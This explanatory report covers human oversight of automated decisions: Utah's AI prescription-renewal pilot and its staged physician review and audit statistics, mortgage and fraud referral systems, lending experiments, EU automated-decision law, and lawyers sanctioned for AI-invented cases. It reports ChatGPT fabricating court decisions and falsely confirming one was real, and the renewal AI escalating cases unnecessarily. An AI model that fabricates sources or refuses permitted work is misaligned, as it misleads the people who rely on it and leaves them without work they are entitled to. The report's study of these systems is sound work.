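The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new drug or change a dose. It can only renew drugs on a list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or the pill bottle. The system then looks up their prescriptions in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It also asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

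If the system cannot match the patient to the prescription, it withholds the renewal and gives the patient an email address for technical support. In other cases, the system, the patient or the pharmacist can escalate the request to a physician.

| Who escalates | When |
|---|---|
| The system | Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule; the case falls outside clinical guidelines or exceeds a preset limit on complexity; pieces of information conflict; the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing harm |
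| The patient | At any point, by asking for a physician |
| The pharmacist | On any clinical concern about a renewal, which arrives with a label showing that it came from an AI |

These triggers resemble the fixed rules of a medical laboratory more than a confidence threshold.

Physician review of the renewals is supposed to shrink in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
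| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The pilot moves from sign-off review to a sample audit. In the second stage, between these two, physicians still see every renewal but can no longer stop it in advance. From then on, the pharmacist is the only professional who can stop a renewal the system has approved.

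Published accounts differ on whether the figure of 250 refers to patients or to renewals in each category of drugs. The signed agreement refers to patients, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But in January 2026, Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* largely explains the difference. The state changed the rule, and each group of drugs now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Because the press reported a count by category as early as January, Doctronic may have planned to work that way before the state changed the text.

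Accounts of the second stage differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in that stage, but that figure fits the third stage. In the second stage, the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal. The changes listed in the FAQ do not affect this requirement, and the state repeated in April 2026 that clinicians would review renewals soon after they were issued.

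Counting by group makes the first stage much longer. The drug list in the agreement has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs, mental health drugs and blood thinners. If these are the groups, physicians have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second stage. The office must also approve each move to the second stage. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results.

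### The first nine months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed everything. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 100 requests, that gives roughly the following:

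| What the AI did | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) |
| Escalated | 28 | 19.3 | 8.7 (found the AI overcautious) |
| Total | 100 | 84.8 | 15.2 |

The escalation rules picked out the more doubtful cases. Physicians thought that 69% of the escalated cases needed a physician's attention, and they wanted more information in only 9% of the others. But the 6.5 questioned renewals matter more for the later stages than the 8.7 unnecessary escalations, because in the third stage such renewals would go straight to a pharmacy and at least nine in ten would never be reviewed.

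Doctronic has also publicized a higher figure, 97% agreement. For that figure, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it. The second physician approved about 4.3 of the 6.5 questioned renewals, which left about 2.2, or 3% of the 72, that neither approved.

This way of counting can only raise the figure, because it includes second reviews only for the renewals that the first physician questioned. If two physicians each objected to 9% of renewals at random, 99% of renewals would have at least one approval, but only 83% would have two. The first physicians' objections in Utah do not look random, because the second physician approved about two thirds of the questioned renewals, rather than the roughly 91% expected if the objections were random. The 91% is therefore the better measure of how often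 a physician would have let the AI's decision stand, and the 3% is a reasonable estimate of how often an objection reflected more than a single physician's habits.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fair standard, since no system can agree with all physicians when they disagree. However, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If that information was incomplete, the physicians and the AI could agree and both be wrong.

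Later figures are less favourable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises data that Doctronic reported to the state and that the radio station KUER published in October 2026. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September, or at most 26%. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern.

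The 26% figure could be so far below 72% for many reasons. The 72% may cover only requests that reached a decision. Patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug not on the list, or given up. When an Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system refused and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The reporter then turned down the prescription, having refilled it recently. A request like this could count as one the AI did not complete, though nothing went wrong.

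The gap suggests that the system may be able to handle a much smaller share of requests alone than the May results implied, though it does not show that the AI made mistakes on the other 1,700 or so requests. The gap also affects how long the first stage will last. At fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, reaching 2,250 would take nearly three years, about the longest that state law allows a pilot to run.

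The 13 safety concerns are hard to turn into a rate without knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. The rate is above 2% if they reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, and about 0.8% if they reviewed 72% of all requests. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, which is compatible with the 13 concerns because a physician who reviews a renewal before it is issued can prevent harm. For the same reason, the lack of adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence of what would happen without that review.

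Reducing the AI's excess caution also carries risks. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, though the state has said it is in no hurry for that change. With looser rules, the AI would approve some of the 8.7 requests per 100 that it now escalates unnecessarily, but probably also some of the 19.3 that it escalates with good reason. The first 250 reviews would then partly describe a system no longer in use.

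Doctronic also has a financial reason to escalate less. It charges $4 for a renewal, but patients the AI refuses can get a free video consultation that normally costs $39. These prices seem to contradict the claim in the state's FAQ that companies in the sandbox gain nothing by escalating less.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* renewals is

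(1 − *r*)^*n*

By convention, a rate is too high to be plausible if this chance is below 5%. For 250 renewals, the highest plausible rate is 1.2%, because 0.988^250 is about 5%. For 1,250 renewals, it is 0.24%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the highest plausible rate.

A system that makes a serious error in one of every 84 renewals could therefore pass the first stage without making any. If it then renewed 10,000 prescriptions, about 120 of those renewals would contain a serious error. The second stage lowers the upper limit on the serious error rate from about 1.2% to 0.24%, provided that the system stays the same throughout and physicians recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, the limits double to 2.4% and 0.48%.

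The limits also apply only to the mix of drugs that physicians reviewed. If 10 of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners and physicians found no errors in them, that result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for those drugs, even though the limit for the whole list is 1.2%. This is a good reason for the state's change to counting by group. But the agreement's blood thinner group also includes aspirin, so in principle 250 aspirin renewals could move the whole group, including the more dangerous drugs, to the second stage.

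In the third stage, the monthly sample has to catch errors that the first two stages missed. The table shows how likely a random sample is to contain at least one error.

| Renewals in the sample | If 1 renewal in 100 is wrong | If 1 renewal in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

At the pilot's 2026 volume, a 10% audit would cover about seven renewals. To get a sample of 500, Doctronic would need 5,000 to 10,000 renewals a month, and even then the audit would more likely than not miss an error that affects one patient in 1,000. A 10% audit would have to draw from about 30,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of including such an error. By then, about 30 patients would have received a wrong renewal, and about 27 of them would be outside the sample. The same calculation applies to a law firm that checks fewer machine-drafted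 letters as its confidence grows.

A small audit is better at detecting a sudden rise in errors. If a software update made 5% of renewals wrong, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong renewal.

Choosing the sample differently can help more than enlarging it. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 renewals, 500 are for blood thinners and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 9,500 have an error rate of 0.05%. Each group then contains about five errors. A random sample of 500 renewals has a 39% chance of including at least one error. If physicians instead spend the same time reviewing all 500 blood thinner renewals, they see all five errors in that group. They would learn nothing about the other 9,500, so a sensible audit would also review a smaller random sample of those.

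### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that each refill is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and interactions, adjust the dose and ask whether the drug still works. Without this, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

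The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it was issued, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI has to make a full clinical assessment at every stage. It invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals, and the state and the board later set up a joint working group.

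The first reason answers the call for immediate suspension but not the objection to automated refills, since the pilot's purpose is to end that review if the results are good. The claim about the AI's assessment is more relevant. Some clinicians approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and an AI that asks every patient about side effects could well be more careful than they are. But the AI's agreement with physicians in the first stage does not show whether it is, because it was not compared with ordinary refills. Neither the board nor the state gave an error rate for those.

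So far, the disagreements between the AI and the physicians do not appear very dangerous. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

### Data the system does not see

Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, gave blood thinners as an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These drugs can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. When Smith sees patients after six months, their medical history has often changed.

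A hypothetical patient has used metformin for diabetes for years. A recent blood test at another clinic shows that her kidneys are working less well, which may mean that she needs a lower dose or a different drug. She feels fine and has not heard about the result. She answers the AI's questions honestly, and Surescripts shows that she picks up her tablets regularly. Nothing conflicts and no trigger applies, so the system renews the prescription. A physician who reviews the renewal with the same information would probably agree, so the case would count as a success in the agreement rate.

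In effect, the missing test result has led to a confident error. In the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They note that public documents do not show that Doctronic's system can read laboratory results or physicians' notes.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) acknowledges that dispensing records do not reliably include laboratory values, blood pressure, new diagnoses or notes from a hospital stay. A drug may still look active in the pharmacy data after a doctor has stopped it. A patient on an antidepressant may not mention a more recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make the drug risky.

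The office considered making the AI's renewals conditional on access to the patient's medical record or a free consultation with a clinician. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reasons of any who decline. It argues that a strict rule could exclude many of the people whom the service might help most, citing a survey which found that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm. The office also notes that many ordinary refills happen without full records. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone, and telehealth doctors often have no earlier records.

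The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Doctronic's system also handles long-term treatment, where records matter most because the prescriber must judge whether a drug that once suited the patient still does.

The office's other main argument is that the list of drugs already excludes those for which records matter most, including drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list in the agreement weakens this argument because it includes metformin, and the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to that drug. The list also includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. As Nonalgorithmic points out, both require blood tests for safe use.

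The office proposed stricter rules for some of the riskier drugs. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, patients would answer the system's questions about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file before the system could release a renewal. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. The state has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

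The requirement for laboratory results on file partly addresses the objection from Jaiswal and colleagues. Even when a system lacks a test result, it can detect that the result is missing. In the metformin example, a rule that escalates every patient without a recent kidney test would have sent the case to a physician. Such rules cause more escalations, particularly for patients whose results are in another clinic's computer, and they do not catch problems that nobody thought to test for. Even so, extending them to more of the list would probably make the later stages safer than a larger audit would, because an auditor who sees only what the AI saw would miss the same errors.

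### Nolla's acne treatment

In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot, also in three stages, in which an AI can issue a first prescription for acne (Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). The AI's task is broader than Doctronic's because it diagnoses patients and starts new treatment, but the drugs are less dangerous. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules block the prescription or escalate the case if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Missing records probably matter less than they do for Doctronic, though a patient may not know that she is pregnant.

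The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ also gives stricter conditions for reducing review. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply for the second stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has not missed any of the blocking rules in hundreds of cases. Doctronic's early results would fall short at 91% or pass at 97%, depending on the counting method, so a numerical standard is of little use unless the agreement also specifies that method. Even no missed rules in 300 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1%.

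In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month and review every reported adverse event. A severe event or a critical system failure pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back full physician review. Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic return to full review, although the state can end that pilot at any time.

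## Financial decisions and guidance: referral to an underwriter, analyst or adviser

Since the mid-1990s, US mortgage lenders have let software approve some applications and pass others to a person. Utah tried this with prescriptions about thirty years later. The best-known mortgage system, Desktop Underwriter, belongs to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders so they can lend again.

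### What a mortgage referral means

A lender enters the applicant's income, debts, assets and credit history into Fannie Mae's underwriting software, which recommends either "Approve" or "Refer with Caution". "Refer with Caution" means that the applicant's combination of risk factors makes serious missed payments more likely than Fannie Mae accepts for loans assessed by the software. For kinds of loan it cannot assess, the software withholds a recommendation and returns "Out of Scope".

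Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) lists the lender's next steps. Someone checks that the income, assets and debts are correct, looks for relevant facts that the software did not have, and resubmits the application if anything has changed. They also look for mistakes in the credit report and for unusual circumstances behind any serious missed payments, such as a long illness. If the recommendation stays the same, an underwriter may still assess the loan by hand under separate rules, if Fannie Mae buys manually underwritten loans of that type.

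A referral can lead to a refusal, although it is not one itself. When the software approves a loan, Fannie Mae may waive some of the guarantees that the lender normally gives about its underwriting. A referred loan does not qualify for this waiver, so the lender has less legal protection and must also spend an underwriter's time on manual review. Some lenders may decide that the loan isn't worth the extra risk and work, and turn the applicant down.

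The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures lenders against borrowers who default. Its scorecard, TOTAL, sorts applications into "Accept" and "Refer". According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, the FHA normally insures an accepted loan without manual underwriting, but a qualified underwriter must assess a referred one. Lenders must not accept or refuse an applicant based on the scorecard alone.

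People can also overrule an "Accept". FHA training material requires the lender to downgrade an accepted application to manual underwriting if the file contains information that the scorecard cannot evaluate. For example, an applicant with an excellent credit history might mention that their employer is about to close. The scorecard's result would be wrong with high confidence, much like that of the Utah system that has no access to a patient's kidney test. Under the rule, the case goes to an underwriter, provided somebody reads the file.

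Both mortgage systems route cases by risk rather than by uncertainty. Suppose a loan earns $10,000 if the borrower repays and loses $90,000 if they default. The lender breaks even at a 10% chance of default. If an applicant has a 15% chance of default, a model that only predicts whether they will repay would be 85% confident that they will, but the lender should still not approve the loan without a closer look.

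Lenders also have trouble measuring their mistakes. They find out when an approved borrower defaults, but they cannot count wrong refusals because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. Manual underwriting helps a little by producing some loans that the software would not have approved. But underwriters approve only the applicants they think are safe, so these borrowers may repay more reliably than referred applicants in general would.

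### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

Banks use a similar arrangement against fraud. A model scores each payment or application, and those that score above a threshold become alerts for an analyst to review. A bank can rank the alerts by expected loss, which is the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount at stake. A $5,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $500, so an analyst would review it before a $200 purchase with an 80% chance of fraud, which has an expected loss of $160.

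Money-laundering alerts often come from fixed rules, such as one that flags repeated cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report. An analyst compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer, then closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who may report the customer to the authorities.

Most alerts are false, mainly because fraud is rare. If 1.1% of 100,000 applications for bank accounts are fraudulent and a model wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones, it produces 4,945 false alerts. Even if the model also caught all 1,100 frauds, 82% of its alerts would be false. The figures for money laundering look worse. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, published a survey of 19 US banks, whose staff had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. One report can cover several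 alerts, so the share of useful alerts may be higher than 4%. But a report is only a suspicion, and banks often never learn whether it was right.

With so many alerts, it matters who reviews which. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a way to divide alerts among analysts with limited time. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Their method is a form of learning to defer, and it has three steps:

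1. A classifier estimates the probability that each alert is a real fraud.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that alert correctly, based on the analyst's past decisions.
3. A program assigns the whole batch at once, to get the highest total chance of correct decisions without giving anyone more alerts than they can handle.

The method needs only one analyst's opinion per training case, which is what a bank's records normally contain. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier separately from the deferral rule. They argue that joint training, which Mozannar and Sontag favoured, makes the classifier weak on the cases normally deferred to analysts, and that this becomes a problem when analysts are away and the classifier has to decide those cases.

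The researchers tested the method on a public collection of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. One version of the alert model wrongly flagged about 5% of legitimate applications and another about 15%. The results imply that roughly 84% to 89% of alerts were false in the first version and 92% to 94% in the second. The researchers also simulated teams of nine analysts, whose errors depended on the details of each application, and gave each analyst and the classifier about a tenth of the alerts.

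In the main scenario, wrongly rejecting a legitimate customer costs 5.7% as much as missing a fraud, so one missed fraud costs as much as about 17 wrong rejections. The table gives the cost of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1.

| Who decides on the alerts | 5% of legitimate applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the bank rejects every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
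| The classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by an earlier method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by the new method | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Compared with random assignment, the new method cut costs by 15% in the first version and 9% in the second. Across all six scenarios, which included other cost ratios, Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% compared with existing methods. A bank would find this saving useful because it requires no extra staff.

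The researchers designed the simulated analysts to do better on average than rejecting every flagged application, so the table is not evidence that human review is worthwhile. The new method also depends on predicting who will be right. When wrong rejections carried a very small penalty and the alert threshold was strict, its predictions of analysts' accuracy were worse than chance, and it did no better than random assignment. Real analysts might be harder or easier to predict than simulated ones, and the test did not include any bank's live queue.

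Even with a good queue, analysts reject many legitimate applicants. In the main scenario with fewer alerts, the simulated analysts stopped about 9 frauds per 100 alerts, missed 2 and rejected 25 legitimate applicants. These rejections follow from the costs, because if a missed fraud is 17 times as bad as a wrong rejection, an analyst should reject an applicant with only a 6% chance of being a fraudster. A bank that counted the harm to rejected customers as well as its own lost business would set the costs differently.

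Alves and colleagues also point out that if the best analyst gets the hardest alerts, that analyst's error rate will rise, and managers who compare error rates may draw the wrong conclusion. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for the model.

Card payments cannot wait for a full batch, so the running tally that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2026 would suit them better.

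### Whether a lender's judgement improves on the model

Two large field experiments on lending seem to give conflicting evidence on the value of human judgement. In one, lenders did better when they had more freedom to depart from a model's recommendation. In the other, an automated underwriter did better than human ones.

The first experiment involved trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores each business customer and recommends how much credit to allow. At the end of November 2018, a random half of 428 suppliers got a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount, while the other half saw only the recommendation.

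Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases. Over the next two months, late payments in their portfolios fell 13% more than in the other group, and their customers' credit scores from a separate agency rose 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts, and it worsened credit risk among customers with many competing suppliers. Suppliers may have accepted this risk to win business, since orders grew much more in the group with the slider. The reported 68% difference in growth is surprisingly large for such a small change, and the order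 figures rely partly on customers' own projections.

In *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland (2020) questions whether private knowledge explains these results. Suppliers made their extra adjustments mainly for newer customers, although they should know more about long-standing ones. Perhaps the slider simply drew attention to certain accounts. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past payments to learn from. Both explanations are plausible, and two months is a short time to tell them apart.

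In the second experiment, one of the ten largest car-loan companies in the United States randomly assigned about two million applications to either an algorithm or human underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report in *Rise of the Machines* that loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those underwritten by people. The loans were risky, with an average interest rate of about 19% and a default rate of about 23%.

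The algorithm was simple by current standards. Jansen and colleagues explain that human underwriters used guidelines to place each loan in a risk tier and charged that tier's rate, while the algorithm put the same kinds of risk factors into a regression equation. Underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex ones. This is a problem for any lender that plans to automate the easy cases and refer the hard ones to underwriters.

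Incentives were part of the reason. Car dealers take bids from several lenders, so an underwriter who wants to win the loan has a reason to offer a low rate. The company had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Jansen and colleagues found that among loans just below that limit, where underwriters could still make a competitive offer, the algorithm's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

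The higher profit was partly due to higher interest rates, not just better judgement of risk. The algorithm charged 0.44 percentage points more on average, which is good for the company but not for borrowers. The study randomly assigned applications, not the resulting loans, so human underwriters may have won different borrowers from the same pool if they made lower bids. This affects how to interpret the result, but the company still has the same reason to prefer the algorithm.

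The two experiments differ mainly in what they compared. At the car-loan company, either people or the algorithm made the decisions. In the trade credit experiment, both groups of suppliers had the model's score and people made all the decisions, so the result only shows the effect of giving them more freedom. Suppliers also deal with their customers directly and can learn things that are not in any database, while the underwriters worked largely from the same file as the algorithm. Suppliers were less likely than the model to err on some identifiable cases, which is the rule's condition for a worthwhile review, and the underwriters apparently had few such cases.

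A third study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), helps to test this explanation. It examined a Chinese company that lends to small businesses and had relied on AI alone from 2021. The AI refused too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates, and the company brought back loan officers in mid-2023. An officer now receives the AI's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

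For loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes to the AI's recommendations lowered profit on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was close to zero, and officers improved on the AI's recommendation in 52% of cases. They did better when they used information that is hard to put into a model, such as the applicant's explanation for a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayments. They did worse when they had personal connections to the applicant, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working late on a Friday. They also made worse decisions when applications were complex or they were tired. These limits on attention explained far more of the variation in results than the extra information did.

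The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved, so the officers were not just accepting its recommendations. But the study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out cases where an officer rejected an applicant whom the AI would have accepted and who would later have defaulted. The officers' average effect may therefore be better than −0.5%.

How a recommendation is presented to loan officers can also affect their decisions. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They did not disagree with it much more often than the others, but their disagreements were more often right, particularly when the factors seemed to contradict the recommendation. This reduced wrong refusals without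 a significant increase in bad loans. Decisions got worse, however, when evaluators disagreed too often. A lender could flag applications in which the factors seem to contradict the recommendation and send them to a person, which would take less staff time than checking every file for contradictions.

### Automated advice and bank chatbots

Financial guidance is harder to review than a loan decision, because there may be no single right answer and a bad investment can do well by luck. An automated investment adviser typically asks about a customer's goals, income and tolerance for risk, then recommends a portfolio. The questionnaire is often its weakest point. For example, a customer might say they need the money in a year but could accept losing half of it. In 2017 guidance, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggested that firms either alert customers to such contradictions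 or flag them for a person to follow up. Like the check for blurred retinal photographs, this looks for problems in the input.

A bank chatbot can misunderstand a question, give a wrong answer about a fee, or fail to notice that a customer is reporting fraud or is in financial trouble. Fixed rules can send some of these subjects straight to staff. For the rest, banks largely depend on the customer to ask for a person. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that customers could get stuck in repetitive loops with a chatbot.

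The European Union has since given consumers a legal right to ask for a person when they deal with a chatbot or automated adviser before buying a financial service online. The right comes from Directive 2023/2673, which applies from 19 June 2026, though more specific EU laws take priority for some products. Like other review that happens only on request, it helps only customers who notice that something is wrong.

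Britain has changed the boundary between guidance and advice. Since April 2026, its "targeted support" rules have let authorised firms suggest a course of action to a group of customers with similar circumstances, without fully assessing each person. For example, a firm might suggest that people who are using up their pensions quickly withdraw money more slowly. The firm has to check that each customer fits the group. Customers who do not fit should not get the suggestion and may need individual advice, which usually costs more.

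The US brokerage regulator FINRA listed AI agents that act without human approval among the risks in its December 2025 oversight report. This is a warning to firms about supervision and does not give customers a right to a human adviser.

People may also value a human adviser for reasons other than accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which customers of a large European savings bank received investment advice from either AI alone or AI together with a human banker. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially on riskier investments, though apparently not because they thought it was better. Customers gained from following the advice in this experiment. If it had been wrong, the banker's involvement would have made the mistake more persuasive, so a firm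 should not add a human name to advice that nobody has properly checked.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

European rules on credit decisions depend heavily on whether a human takes part in making them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

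This seems to leave an easy way around the rule. A credit agency can calculate a score automatically and leave the decision to a bank. The agency can then argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that one of its employees made it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but refused to say how it weighted the factors, which it regarded as a trade secret. It also said that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

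The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability, that SCHUFA calculated this one automatically, and that the score significantly affected the applicant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

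The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know but would have no duty under Article 22. Treating the score as a decision places the duty on SCHUFA, which can explain the score.

Suppose two banks buy the same score. At the first, an employee confirms the refusal of every applicant who scores below a certain number. At the second, an underwriter reads the files of low-scoring applicants, asks for more documents and approves a third of them. The score is very likely a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so banks between these two cases cannot be sure whether the score counts as a decision. An agency's legal position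 is also hard to determine because it depends on how its customers use the score.

The judgment does not ban credit scores, because an agency can still rely on one of the exceptions. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one. In a second case, about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach a result. Giving them a complex formula is not enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

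The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives applicants for consumer loans a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This avoids much of the argument about what "solely" means, because the right applies even if an employee took part in the original decision. Applicants can ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision.

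These rights make review on appeal more useful in lending than in eye screening, because refused applicants know they were refused. But they cannot easily tell whether the refusal was a mistake, and those who are confident with paperwork are probably more likely to challenge it. Someone who receives a loan they cannot afford has little reason to appeal until the payments become a problem.

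## Legal guidance: approval before advice is given

Unlike a refused loan applicant, a client who gets bad legal advice may not notice a problem until a court rejects the claim or a deadline passes. Language models make bad advice harder to spot, because an answer that relies on an invented court decision has the same tone, layout and citation style as a sound one. Legal services therefore tend to have a reviewer approve every output before the client sees it.

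### Invented cases and the duty to check

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and in June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined them $5,000. Law lecturer Damien Charlotin counts ten invented decisions in the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such rulings. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Looking up the decision in a law library's database would have settled the question in a minute or two.

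A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, and they cannot delegate that duty to a research tool. Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

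The number of known cases has grown quickly. At the end of 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By May 2026 it held 1,398. The legal technology company Vaquill reports a count of 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database gained about five cases a day in 2026, up from fewer than two a day in 2025. The number of filings written with AI has presumably grown too, so the increase does not necessarily mean that lawyers have become more careless. The database also leaves out invented cases that went unnoticed.

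Of the fifty latest entries that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 concern people who represented themselves, so sign-off by a lawyer could not have prevented those cases. Courts usually gave these people a warning. Another 18 entries concern lawyers, and they list payments of $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of them. The Supreme Court of Alabama imposed the largest in *Ibach v. Stewart*, where a lawyer had cited five invented cases and used three false quotations. The court doubled the costs the lawyer had to pay and referred the matter to the bar.

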